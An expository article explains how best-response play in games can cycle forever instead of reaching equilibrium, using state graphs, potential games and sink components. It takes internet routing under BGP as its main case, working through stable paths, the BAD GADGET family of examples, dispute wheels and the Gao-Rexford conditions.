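# Sink equilibria and game dynamics that never settle, with internet routing as the main case

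## Games, best responses and the graph of moves

Game theory studies situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its best-known idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices that nobody has a reason to change alone. Players rarely start at one. In some games they reach one by switching whenever they can do better, until nobody wants to move. In others, every switch gives another player a reason to switch, and play cycles forever. The best-studied practical case is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's independently run networks use to choose routes for traffic. BGP can oscillate permanently even though every network always takes the route it prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that play can circulate in but never leave.

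### Profiles, responses and equilibrium

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) set out the model that almost all later work uses. A finite game has a finite number of players, and each player has a finite list of options, called pure strategies. A profile, or state, consists of one pure strategy for every player. Each player also has a payoff function, which gives that player a number for every profile.

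When the other players' strategies are fixed, a better response is a switch that raises a player's payoff, and a best response is a strategy that gives the player the highest payoff available. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is already using a best response, so no player gains by switching alone.

Two small games show how differently play can unfold. In both, the players Row and Column each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. In Coordination, both want the coins to match. In Matching Pennies, Row wants a match and Column wants a mismatch. The table gives Row's payoff first.

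| Row, Column | Coordination | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| heads, tails | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| tails, heads | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| tails, tails | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In best-response dynamics, players keep switching, in some order, to a best response. Coordination settles after at most one switch. If the coins differ, the first player to move turns its coin over, both players then get 1, and neither wants to move again. This relies on the players moving one at a time. If both turned their coins over at once, they would still mismatch. Matching pennies never settles, because Column wants to switch whenever the coins match and Row wants to switch whenever they differ.

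### The state graph

A drawing makes this easier to see. The state graph of a game has one node for each profile and an arc from one profile to another wherever a single player would make that switch. For matching pennies there are four nodes, and the arcs are these:

- From (heads, heads), Column is losing and turns to tails. The arc goes to (heads, tails).
- From (heads, tails), Row is losing and turns to tails. The arc goes to (tails, tails).
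- From (tails, tails), Column is losing again and turns back to heads. The arc goes to (tails, heads).
- From (tails, heads), Row turns back to heads, and the arc goes to (heads, heads), where the list began.

Every node has exactly one arc out, so play must cycle through these four steps. The graph of Coordination has the same four nodes and also has four arcs. Two arcs leave (heads, tails), one for each player's possible switch, and two leave (tails, heads). All four end at (heads, heads) or (tails, tails), which have no arcs out. Pure Nash equilibria are exactly the nodes with no arcs out.

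There are two versions of the state graph. The best-response graph has arcs only for switches to a best response, while the preference graph has an arc for every better response. With two strategies per player the versions coincide, since there is only one other strategy to switch to. With three they can disagree about whether play settles. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, give this example, in which Row picks a, b or c and Column picks x, y or z:

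| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −3, 3 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **b** | −4, 4 | 0, 0 | −6, 6 |
| **c** | −5, 5 | −6, 6 | 0, 0 |

The profile (a, x) is a pure Nash equilibrium, but players who start at (b, y) and always make best responses never reach it. At (b, y) Column has 0, and its best response is z, worth 6. Row then has −6 and moves to c for 0, Column moves to y for 6, and Row moves back to b. This cycle is matching pennies again, in the bottom right corner of the table. But at (b, y) Column could also improve by moving to x, worth 4. Row's best response is then a, which brings them to the equilibrium. Allowing smaller improvements can therefore let players escape a best-response cycle.

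State graphs also grow quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 profiles, and thirty have more than a billion, so the graphs of most games of practical interest are too large to draw and inspect.

### Strongly connected components

We need the concept of a strongly connected component to describe where play can get stuck in a larger graph. Two nodes belong to the same strongly connected component if each can be reached from the other by following arcs. For example, suppose a graph has six nodes. Arcs run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, forming a triangle. There is also an arc from F to A, an arc from C to D, and arcs in both directions between D and E. The components are F by itself, the triangle A, B, C, and the pair D, E.

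Shrinking each component to one dot turns the picture into a line from F to the triangle to the pair. No directed graph has loops after this shrinking, because components on a loop could reach one another and so would be a single component. A walk that leaves a component therefore never returns to it. In the drawing, a walker may circle the triangle indefinitely, but once it steps to D it stays within D and E.

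In matching pennies, all four profiles form one component. In Coordination, each profile is its own component. In the best-response graph of the three-by-three game, the cycle of four is a component with no exit, but in the preference graph the cycle belongs to a component of eight profiles, everything except (a, x), with exits that all lead to (a, x).

### Potential games

For some games, a short proof shows that play stops. Suppose we can assign a number P to every profile so that any player's improving switch raises P. Then a run of improving switches never repeats a profile, and because there are finitely many profiles, the run must end. No player has an improving switch at the last profile, so it is a pure Nash equilibrium. The function P is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. In Coordination, P can be 1 when the coins match and 0 when they do not.

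Traffic is a less obvious case. Drivers choose among roads, and the travel time on each road depends on how many drivers use it. (Robert Rosenthal introduced games of this kind, congestion games, in 1973.) For each road, add up the travel time one driver would have alone, the time each would have with two drivers, and so on up to the present number. Then add the totals for all roads. When a driver leaves a road that n drivers use for one that m others use, the sum loses the first road's travel time at n and gains the second road's travel time at m + 1. This is exactly the change in the driver's own travel time, so every switch that saves the driver time lowers the sum. Minus the sum is therefore a potential, and drivers who switch only to save time eventually stop switching. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the general class of games in 1996, required the potential to change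 in fixed proportion to the mover's gain, as this one does. The stopping argument requires only that the potential rise whenever the mover gains.

Conversely, if the state graph has no cycle, the game has a potential. Milchtaich (2026) gives a short proof in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*. Let P at a profile be minus the length of the longest path that starts there. Each move leads to a profile whose longest path is shorter, so P rises. Having a potential, having no cycle and always coming to a stop are therefore equivalent. A single cycle rules out a potential, because P would have to rise at every move and still return to its starting value.

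Play may fail to settle even in games much less artificial than matching pennies. Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability*, study players who build a communication network by buying links that are active only at chosen instants. Each player's cost is α for every link it buys plus the sum of its distances to all the other players. For α of at least 3, they found a best-response cycle of six moves in which three players keep adding and dropping their direct links to the same target. The game still has pure equilibria, including one in which every pair of players has a direct link active at instant 1. So the existence of a stable profile does not guarantee that players will find it.

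### Weakly acyclic games

Many games fall between those that always settle and those that never can. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some path of switches leads to a pure Nash equilibrium, though other paths may cycle.

Milchtaich illustrates the difference with a two-stage game. The first player goes left or right, and the second player then picks either a generous outcome (1 for the first player, 0 for the second) or a selfish one (0 and 1) on that side. A strategy for the second player is a plan for both sides. Suppose the plan is selfish on the left and generous on the right. The first player goes right. The second player then switches to selfish on the right and also to generous on the left, which doesn't affect its payoff while the first player is on the right. The first player goes left, the second player switches back, and this produces the four-step cycle of matching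 pennies. Yet at either of its turns the second player could have chosen to be selfish on both sides, which is just as good a response, and the first player would then have gained nothing by moving. Every finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, such as chess, is weakly acyclic in this way. Arieli and Young (2016) list other examples in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, including potential games, coordination games and games solvable by repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies.

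Play in a weakly acyclic game is certain to stop eventually if every permitted switch at each profile has some positive probability. From any profile, play then has at least some chance p of reaching an equilibrium within a fixed number of moves. The chance that it fails to do so in k successive stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The same holds when all players move at once, provided each of them sometimes stays put. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that best-response play with this kind of inertia reaches a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. A fixed order of moves gives no such guarantee, since it may lead play away from equilibrium every time.

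Even when play eventually gets near equilibrium, it can take a long time. Arieli and Young replace each player with a large population whose members revise their choices at random times. They construct a three-player game, with eight strategies in total, in which the time to get near equilibrium grows exponentially with the size of the populations.

If best responses can lead to an equilibrium from every starting point, then better responses can too, because every switch to a best response that raises the payoff is also a better response. The converse is false, as the three-by-three game above shows. For ruling out cycles, the implication runs the other way, since if the preference graph has no cycles, neither does the best-response graph.

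### Mixed equilibria and why players may not reach them

Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if players may randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player has a mixed strategy and none can raise its expected payoff by changing its own. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal only at q = 1/2. At any other q, Row would play one side for certain, and Column would then want to play the other side for certain. So in the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2.

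Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in this wider sense. His proof uses a rule that takes any mixed profile and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would do better than the player's current mixture. The profiles that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such profile. The theorem does not imply that applying the rule repeatedly will lead to an equilibrium. When a disc rotates about its centre, for example, the centre stays still and every other point circles it for ever. The process built on Nash's rule does cycle in some games, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*.

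Players who switch between pure strategies can never be at the equilibrium of matching pennies, because it is not one of the four nodes of the state graph. Over many rounds of the cycle, each player shows heads half the time, but an onlooker could predict every move. Players at the equilibrium also have no incentive to keep mixing evenly. Row is indifferent between heads and tails while Column mixes evenly, and if Column drifts to 51 per cent heads, Row's best response becomes heads every time.

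Cleverer adjustment rules can also fail to reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best-response switching is uncoupled, and so is nearly any rule one would describe as learning by experience.

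One of their proofs uses a three-player variant of matching pennies in which each player wants to differ from the next one in a circle. The only equilibrium has everyone playing each option with probability one half. A slight change to the third player's payoffs can move the first player's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51. The first player cannot see that change, so while the other two stay at one half, its adjustment rule must leave it at rest at both 0.5 and 0.51. Nothing therefore pulls it back to 0.5 after a small deviation, and the same is true of the other two players. For the equilibrium to be stable in the sense they require, the rates at which the three players' own deviations grow would have to add up to a negative number, but each rate is zero. Players who know their own payoffs and the others' strategies can check whether they are in equilibrium, but that information is not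 enough to guarantee that they reach one.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no dynamics, uncoupled or not, converge to the Nash equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that this result is narrower than it seems, because the proof relies on a strong definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences among its payoffs that almost no game has. Without such coincidences, there is always a rule that works, which is to pick one equilibrium and have everybody move straight towards it. But the players would first have to find that equilibrium, and nobody has an efficient method for doing so. No known rule is both efficient to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists, unless finding equilibria turns out to be easy.

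## How BGP turns route choice into a game

Internet routing is a game whose players, the networks, actually use best responses. Under BGP, the protocol they share, each network takes the best route available to it and switches when a better one appears or the current one disappears.

### How BGP picks a route

An autonomous system is a network, or a group of networks, under one administration that presents a single routing plan to other networks. Internet providers, universities and large companies run them. An automated report of 5 December 2026 on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, counted 79,972 autonomous systems, of which 11,244 carried traffic between other networks. The average path to a destination ran through 4.7 autonomous systems.

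Networks use BGP to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Each announcement a network sends its neighbours names a block of internet addresses and describes the path to it, including a list of the autonomous systems along the way. A network that passes an announcement on adds its own number to the list. If a network finds its own number already there, it discards the route, since using it would send traffic in a circle. Networks choose a route for each block separately, and the December report listed more than a million blocks.

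Each network sets its own import and export policies. The import policy determines which announcements the network accepts and how highly it rates them. The export policy determines which of its chosen routes it announces to which neighbours. *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin, 1996) gives two ordinary reasons for such policies. A provider may want to carry only certain kinds of other people's traffic, and a customer may want its traffic to go through a particular national backbone.

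When a network has several routes to the same block, it narrows them down in a fixed order. Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, a draft revision of the standard, give this order:

1. the highest local preference, a number that the network itself attaches to the route
2. the fewest autonomous systems on the path
3. the lowest origin code, which records how the route first entered BGP
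4. the lowest multi-exit discriminator, a neighbour's hint about which of several links to use, compared only between routes from that same neighbour
5. routes learned from another autonomous system ahead of routes learned internally
6. the cheapest internal path to the point where traffic leaves the network
7. the lowest identifying number of the announcing router, and then the lowest address

Because local preference comes first, a network can prefer a long route to a short one for any reason. The draft calls the calculation of this number "a local matter", and networks do not send the number to one another. The one restriction is that the preference for a route may not depend on what other routes are available. Each network therefore rates its routes by a fixed rule, much as a payoff function rates profiles. The multi-exit discriminator is a partial exception, because a comparison that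 applies only to some pairs of routes does not always fit into a single ranking.

### The stable paths problem

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, stripped BGP down to little more than these rankings. Their model has one destination and treats each autonomous system as a single point. It ignores the multi-exit discriminator, the BGP sessions inside a network and the merging of address blocks. An instance of the stable paths problem consists of:

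- A graph, with a node for each network and an edge for each link. Node 0, the origin, is the destination.
- For every other node v, a set P(v) of permitted paths from v to 0, none of which visits a node twice. P(v) always includes the empty path, which means having no route.
- For every such node, a ranking function λ, which gives each path p in P(v) a whole number λ(v, p). A higher number means a better path. The empty path has rank 0, and every other path ranks above it. Two paths may have the same rank only if they begin with the same link.

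The condition on equal ranks ensures that v always has a single best choice, because each neighbour offers only one path at a time.

A path belongs to P(v) only if the policies of the networks along it allow each one to announce the path and each recipient to accept it. So P(v) depends on the policies of distant networks as well as on v's own.

An assignment π gives each node v one path π(v) from P(v). Node v's choices under π are the permitted paths that go first to some neighbour w and then follow w's path π(w). The assignment is stable if every node has the highest-ranked of its choices, or the empty path if it has no choices. In a stable assignment, if v routes through w, the rest of v's path is w's path, so the routes form a tree with the origin at its root.

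Older routing protocols, which run inside a single organisation, solve a shortest-paths problem. Everyone in the organisation agrees on what makes a path good, so the protocol has a common quantity to minimise. In a stable assignment of BGP routes, each node has the best path available given its neighbours' choices, but the assignment need not minimise anything. A stable assignment may not exist, and Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

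### The Simple Path Vector Protocol

Griffin and colleagues also defined an abstract version of BGP, the Simple Path Vector Protocol, by which nodes look for a stable assignment without any central coordination. Each node v remembers its current path and the latest path it has received from each neighbour. Messages on a link arrive in the order in which the sender sent them, and none goes missing, but they may take any amount of time. Node v handles a message from its neighbour w as follows:

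1. Receive: v takes the oldest unread message from w. It contains the path that w had adopted when it sent the message.
2. Store: v replaces its previous record of w's path with this one.
3. Choose: v puts itself at the front of each path it has stored, throws out the results that are not in P(v), and picks the highest-ranked of the rest.
4. Announce: if this differs from v's current path, v adopts it and sends it to all its neighbours. Otherwise v sends nothing.

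A message can leave v worse off. If v was routing through w and w has changed its path, v's old route no longer exists, and v may have to take one it ranks lower. Networks therefore change routes both when a better one appears and when they lose the one they had.

The protocol has converged once no messages are in transit. At that point every node's records match the routes its neighbours are using, and every node is using its best available route, so the assignment is stable. If an instance has no stable assignment, the messages therefore never stop. The protocol can also run forever when a stable assignment exists.

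Griffin and colleagues call an instance safe if the protocol converges under every fair schedule. A schedule is the order in which nodes act and messages arrive, and it is fair if every message eventually gets through.

### Networks as players

*Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) models route choice in BGP with a One-Round Game. The players are all the networks except the destination, and each player's strategy is the neighbour it chooses to send its traffic to. Together, these choices determine where everyone's traffic goes. A network's payoff is the value it places on its resulting route, or 0 if its traffic never arrives.

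A network chooses a route by choosing a neighbour, because the neighbour's own strategy determines the rest of the route. *Network Games* (Godfrey, 2013) describes the same game with whole routes as strategies and a payoff of minus infinity for any route the neighbour is not offering. In both versions, a stable assignment is a pure Nash equilibrium because no network can get a better route by switching alone.

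Levin and colleagues model the protocol itself as a Convergence Game with infinitely many rounds. In each round a scheduler picks the networks that act. It may delay or lose messages, but it may not exclude a network forever. A network playing its best response reads the latest announcements, chooses the neighbour with the best route and announces the result, as BGP routers do. *The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008) also treats BGP as best-response dynamics, and studies its oscillations together with sink equilibria.

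The match with the state graph is exact when networks move one at a time and know their neighbours' current choices. In practice, announcements take time to arrive, so a network may respond to a choice its neighbour has already abandoned.

Levin and colleagues show that a self-interested network sometimes has reason to break the protocol, even where the networks' rankings guarantee that BGP will converge. For example, it might announce a route that it does not have. If networks can check that the routes their neighbours announce exist, then in these cases no network gains by deviating, and no group can deviate in a way that improves one member's route without harming another member. The theorem does not cover rankings that conflict in a circle, like those in the next example.

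### Three networks that never settle

Varadhan and colleagues were the first to describe permanent oscillation in BGP. In 1996, it was widely believed that protocols of this kind always converge, whatever preferences the networks have. In their counterexample, each of three networks has a direct route to the destination but prefers its neighbour's direct route. They reproduced the oscillation on a laboratory testbed by configuring a publicly available BGP program with such preferences. They knew of no case on the live internet, and suggested that commercial routing policies were still too simple to produce one.

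Griffin and colleagues later gave the name BAD GADGET to a similar four-network example. The version with three networks is easier to follow. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a link to the destination, 0, and links to one another. Writing 1-3-0 for the path from 1 through 3 to 0, their rankings are:

- 1 prefers 1-3-0 to 1-0
- 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0
- 3 prefers 3-2-0 to 3-0

No other paths are permitted. Suppose that 1 starts on its favourite path and the other two on their direct ones.

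| Switch | What happens | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | 2 is on 2-0, so 3 takes 3-2-0 | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | **3-2-0** |
| 2 | 3 has left 3-0, so 1 falls back to 1-0 | **1-0** | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 3 | 1 is on 1-0, so 2 takes 2-1-0 | 1-0 | **2-1-0** | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | 2 has left 2-0, so 3 falls back to 3-0 | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | **3-0** |
| 5 | 3 is on 3-0, so 1 takes 1-3-0 | **1-3-0** | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
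| 6 | 1 has left 1-0, so 2 falls back to 2-0 | 1-3-0 | **2-0** | 3-0 |

After six switches, every network is back on its starting route and the cycle repeats. Each time one network upgrades to a route it prefers, it takes away the route another network was using, which forces that network back to a less preferred one.

The networks never settle, whatever their starting point or order of moves, because no assignment is stable. Network 1 always has either 1-3-0 or 1-0. If a stable assignment had network 1 on 1-3-0, network 3 would be on 3-0. Network 3 prefers 3-2-0, so that path must be unavailable, which means network 2 is on 2-1-0 rather than 2-0. But 2-1-0 requires network 1 to be on 1-0. If network 1 is on 1-0 instead, network 2 takes 2-1-0, which leaves network 3 with 3-0. Network 1 would then switch to 1-3-0, which it prefers, so this assignment is not stable either.

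The state graph confirms this. It has eight profiles, because each of the three networks can go direct or through its neighbour. Six are the rows of the table, and each has exactly one arc out, to the next row. These six form a cycle with no exit, so they are a component like the four profiles of matching pennies. In the other two profiles, either everyone goes direct, or everyone forwards to a neighbour and traffic goes in circles. From either of these, any network's move leads into the cycle.

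Each switch gives the network that makes it a better route at the time, but all three networks would be better off if one of them stopped switching. In the Convergence Game, Levin and colleagues give a network a payoff of 0 if its route never stops changing. If 3 stayed on 3-0, then 1 would keep its favourite path and the other two would keep their direct ones. But 1 or 2 could stay on its direct path instead, and the protocol has no way to determine which network should.

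Varadhan and colleagues noticed that a packet moving in step with the route changes could circulate indefinitely. In the table, network 1 can hand a packet to 3 after switch 1, 3 can hand it to 2 after switch 3, and 2 can hand it back to 1 after switch 5, even though the three networks' choices never form a loop at any single moment.

*BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), the version of the standard still in force, advises networks to avoid unstable routes and not to make "rapid, spontaneous changes" to their choices. It leaves "unstable" and "rapid" to be defined through experience. But none of the six switches is spontaneous, because the standard's own decision process requires each one in response to a neighbour's announcement.

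### Four more gadgets

Griffin and colleagues built five examples to show how slight differences in the rankings change the outcome. Four of them include a fourth network, linked to networks 2 and 3. The table lists each network's permitted paths, best first.

| Gadget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Stable assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 1-3-0, 1-0 | 2-1-0, 2-0 | 3-0 | 4-3-0, 4-2-0 | one |
| NAUGHTY | 1-3-0, 1-0 | 2-1-0, 2-0 | 3-4-2-0, 3-0 | 4-3-0, 4-2-0 | one |
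| BAD | 1-3-0, 1-0 | 2-1-0, 2-0 | 3-4-2-0, 3-0 | 4-2-0, 4-3-0 | none |
| BAD BACKUP | 1-3-0, 1-0 | 2-1-0, 2-0 | 3-4-2-0, 3-0 | 4-0, 4-2-0, 4-3-0 | one |
| DISAGREE | 1-2-0, 1-0 | 2-1-0, 2-0 | | | two |

This form of BAD GADGET is the three-network example with network 4 added, so that 3 reaches 2 through 4. One possible round takes nine route changes, and partway through it 4 has no route.

**GOOD GADGET** always settles. Network 3 has only one path, 3-0, and once 3 takes it, 1 can keep its favourite, 1-3-0. Network 2 then cannot have 2-1-0 and stays on 2-0, and 4 takes 4-3-0. Networks 1 and 2 both prefer a longer path to a shorter one, and 1 uses its longer path, so a preference for longer paths is not enough to cause oscillation. That also requires a circle of networks whose choices depend on one another, and 3 breaks the circle here because it has no alternative path.

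NAUGHTY GADGET adds the path 3-4-2-0 to the top of node 3's preference list. The only stable assignment is still the one that GOOD GADGET has. When node 4 uses 4-3-0, the path 3-4-2-0 is not available, so node 3 has to stay on 3-0.

But play may never get there. Suppose 1 and 2 are on 1-3-0 and 2-0, 3 is on 3-0, and 4 is on 4-2-0. If 3 and 4 move at the same instant, 3 takes 3-4-2-0 and 4 takes 4-3-0. Each new route relies on a path the other has just given up. When they next move together, they go back to 3-0 and 4-2-0, and the cycle can repeat forever. Networks 1 and 2 can also take turns without breaking the cycle, as long as they act only while 3 is on 3-0, when they have no reason to change.

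If 4 moves alone, it takes 4-3-0 and the oscillation ends at once. If 3 moves alone, it gets 3-4-2-0, which makes network 1 lose 1-3-0. Then 2 takes 2-1-0, 4 is left with no route, 3 goes back to 3-0, and 4 finally takes 4-3-0. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, in *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, counted 81 states in the graph of this example, which has arcs for simultaneous moves as well as single ones. They drew one strongly connected component with eleven states. Play can stay in this component indefinitely, but it can also leave, unlike in the cycle in BAD GADGET. So an operator who sees a long oscillation cannot conclude that no stable assignment exists. Varadhan and colleagues had already found a four-network example that settled from some starting states and oscillated from others.

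**DISAGREE** has two networks, 1 and 2, and a destination, 0. Each network would rather route through the other than go direct, but they cannot both do so at once. In one stable assignment, 1 uses 1-2-0 and 2 goes direct. In the other, 2 uses 2-1-0 and 1 goes direct. If both start out going direct, whichever moves first gets its preferred route, though they can also oscillate if they always move together. The rankings alone therefore do not determine the routes. Suppose 1 is using 1-2-0 and 2's direct link fails. Network 1 falls back to 1-0, and 2 takes 2-1-0. When the link is repaired, 2 keeps its new path because it prefers it, so the routes have changed even though the links are the same as before the failure.

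The two-network DISAGREE and the three-network BAD GADGET are the same construction in different sizes. In both, the networks form a ring, and each prefers the route through the next network's direct path to its own direct path. In a stable assignment, a network goes through the next one exactly when that one goes direct, so direct and indirect paths must alternate around the ring. A ring with an even number of networks, such as DISAGREE, therefore has two stable assignments, and a ring with an odd number, such as BAD GADGET, has none.

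**BAD BACKUP** is BAD GADGET with a direct link from 4 to the destination, which 4 ranks above everything else. Network 4 therefore always uses 4-0. Network 3 can never get 3-4-2-0, which depends on 4 using 4-2-0, so it settles on 3-0. Network 1 then gets 1-3-0, and 2 stays on 2-0. The protocol reaches this assignment from any starting state. If the link from 4 to 0 fails, the system becomes BAD GADGET and the networks oscillate indefinitely, even though none of them has changed its policy. Networks 1 and 2 may have no information about the failed link.

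Tests on the working network would not have revealed this problem. Griffin and colleagues therefore call an instance robust if it is safe and remains safe after any set of links fails. GOOD GADGET is robust, but BAD BACKUP is not.

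## Circular preferences between networks, and rules that exclude them

In DISAGREE and BAD GADGET, each network in a ring prefers to route through the next one. Griffin and colleagues generalised this ring to the "dispute wheel". They proved that BGP always settles if the networks' rankings contain no dispute wheel.

### The dispute wheel

A dispute wheel consists of two or more networks u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, called pivots, arranged in a circle so that u₁ follows uₖ. Each pivot uᵢ has two paths:

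- a spoke Qᵢ, which is a permitted path from uᵢ to the destination
- a rim path Rᵢ, which runs from uᵢ to the next pivot uᵢ₊₁

Joining Rᵢ to the next pivot's spoke Qᵢ₊₁ gives uᵢ another route to the destination. This route must be permitted, and uᵢ must rank it at least as high as its own spoke.

The three-network example is the simplest wheel with three pivots. Each network ranks the path in the last column above its spoke.

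| Pivot | Spoke | Rim path | Rim path and next spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-0 | 1-3 | 1-3-0 |
| 3 | 3-0 | 3-2 | 3-2-0 |
| 2 | 2-0 | 2-1 | 2-1-0 |

DISAGREE is a wheel with two pivots. Spokes and rim paths can also pass through other networks, and the same network may appear more than once in a wheel. NAUGHTY GADGET has a wheel with pivots 1, 3 and 2, whose rim runs through 4 on the way from 3 to 2. It also has a smaller wheel with pivots 3 and 4, because 3 prefers 3-4-2-0 to 3-0 and 4 prefers 4-3-0 to 4-2-0. Networks 3 and 4 are the two that can oscillate forever by moving at the same instant.

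### What the absence of a wheel guarantees

If there is no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, and the protocol reaches it under every fair schedule. Both facts remain true after any set of links fails.

Griffin and colleagues prove that a stable assignment exists by building one outwards from the destination, which is the only settled network at the start. A direct path goes straight from an unsettled network to a settled one and then follows the settled network's route. In each round, every unsettled network whose best remaining path is direct settles on that path. A settled network never has a reason to switch, because no choice by the unsettled networks can give it a better route.

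In GOOD GADGET, network 3 settles on 3-0 in the first round. Networks 1 and 4 then settle on 1-3-0 and 4-3-0. This rules out 2-1-0, so network 2 settles on 2-0 in the third round. In the three-network example, no network settles in the first round, because each has a direct path but prefers an indirect one.

Getting stuck in this way always produces a wheel. Let u₁ be any unsettled network with a direct path Q₁. Its best remaining path isn't direct, so it passes through at least one other unsettled network before it reaches a settled one. Let u₂ be the last unsettled network on that path. The part from u₁ to u₂ is a rim path, and the rest is a direct path for u₂, which serves as the spoke Q₂. But u₂ is stuck as well, so it prefers a path through some u₃, and so on. There are finitely many networks, so the sequence eventually repeats one, which closes the wheel.

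A similar walk shows that there cannot be two stable assignments, A and B, without a wheel. The walk starts at a network that prefers its route in B to its route in A, and follows the B route to the last network before the destination whose routes differ between A and B. Everything beyond that network is the same in both, so it could have used its B route in A. It didn't, so it prefers its A route. The walk then follows that A route to the last network whose routes differ, which prefers its B route by the same argument. As the walk keeps alternating, it must eventually repeat a network, and the repeating part is a wheel whose spokes are the routes that the networks turned down.

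If the protocol ran forever, some networks would keep changing routes while others might eventually stop. At least one of the changing networks would keep switching between a path that leads straight to a stopped network and a better path through other changing networks. As before, tracing these better paths gives a wheel. Link failures cannot create a wheel, because they only remove paths.

### Wheels without oscillation

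A wheel is necessary but not sufficient for permanent oscillation. BAD BACKUP has the same wheel as BAD GADGET but settles as long as network 4 keeps its own link to the destination.

Other systems with a wheel stay safe whatever routes the networks withhold from one another. *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) gives an example with three networks that each prefer the long way round to their direct path, and their direct path to the shorter indirect one. Network 1, for instance, ranks 1-3-2-0 first, then 1-0, then 1-3-0. The favourites and the direct paths form a wheel. But 1 can use 1-3-2-0 only if 3 is using 3-2-0, and 3 prefers 3-0 to that path. When no routes are withheld, all three networks therefore settle on their direct paths.

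Withholding a route is called filtering, and networks do it constantly, since announcing a route to a neighbour amounts to offering to carry its traffic. Feamster and colleagues found that filtering can make a system cycle forever if it contains a dispute ring, which is a wheel with at least three pivots in which no network appears twice. Some choice of filters leaves only the ring's own paths, and the result is an enlarged version of the three-network example. They also found a six-network system that has a wheel but no ring and can still oscillate.

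### Rankings based on cost

Suppose every link has a positive cost in each direction, and no network prefers a more expensive path to a cheaper one. Write c for the total cost of a path. A wheel would require, for every pivot,

c(Rᵢ) + c(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ c(Qᵢ).

When these inequalities are added around the wheel, each spoke's cost appears once on each side and cancels, leaving c(R₁) + … + c(Rₖ) ≤ 0. This is impossible if all costs are positive, so no such system has a wheel. In particular, BGP always settles if networks prefer the path with the fewest networks on it. It also settles when some networks list their own number several times to make a path look longer.

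Varadhan and colleagues had suspected that only shortest-path routing was provably safe. Griffin and colleagues refuted this with a system called INCOHERENT, in which network 1 prefers 1-2-3-0 to 1-0 and network 4 prefers 4-3-1-0 to 4-3-0. If these preferences came from link costs, the links 1-2, 2-3 and 3-1 would have to cost zero or less in total. The system is still safe because it has no dispute wheel.

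### The Gao-Rexford conditions

Looking for a wheel requires knowing everyone's rankings, which networks mostly keep private. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, proposed rules that each network could follow without revealing its policies. The rules depend on business relationships. A customer pays its provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. A customer route is one whose next network is a customer, and peer routes and provider routes are defined in the same way. There are three conditions:

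- **Preference:** a network ranks every customer route above every peer or provider route. It may order the routes within each group as it likes.
- **Export:** a network announces its own addresses and its customer routes to everyone, but announces its peer and provider routes only to its customers.
- **Hierarchy:** no network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other networks.

Commercial interest supports all three. A network doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic, so it has a financial reason to prefer customer routes. If it announced a provider's routes to a peer, it would carry traffic between the two without payment from either. The hierarchy is plausible because a network usually buys service from a larger one. A metropolitan network might buy from a regional provider, which buys from a national provider, and the national provider is unlikely to buy from the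 metropolitan network. Levin and colleagues state a stricter version of the preference rule, in which peer routes also rank above provider routes, but the guarantee doesn't need this.

Together, the conditions exclude dispute wheels. Suppose a wheel has a pivot whose spoke is a customer route. The pivot ranks the path along the rim at least as high, so that path is a customer route too. Customers announce only their own addresses and their customer routes to their providers, so every step of the path goes from a provider to a customer. The next pivot's spoke is therefore also a customer route, and the same reasoning applies all the way around. Every step of the rim then goes from provider to customer, which the hierarchy condition forbids.

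If no spoke is a customer route, each pivot can announce its spoke only to its customers. They receive it as a provider route and can pass it on only to their own customers, and so on back along the rim to the previous pivot. The rim is therefore a cycle in which each network is a customer of the next, which the hierarchy condition also forbids.

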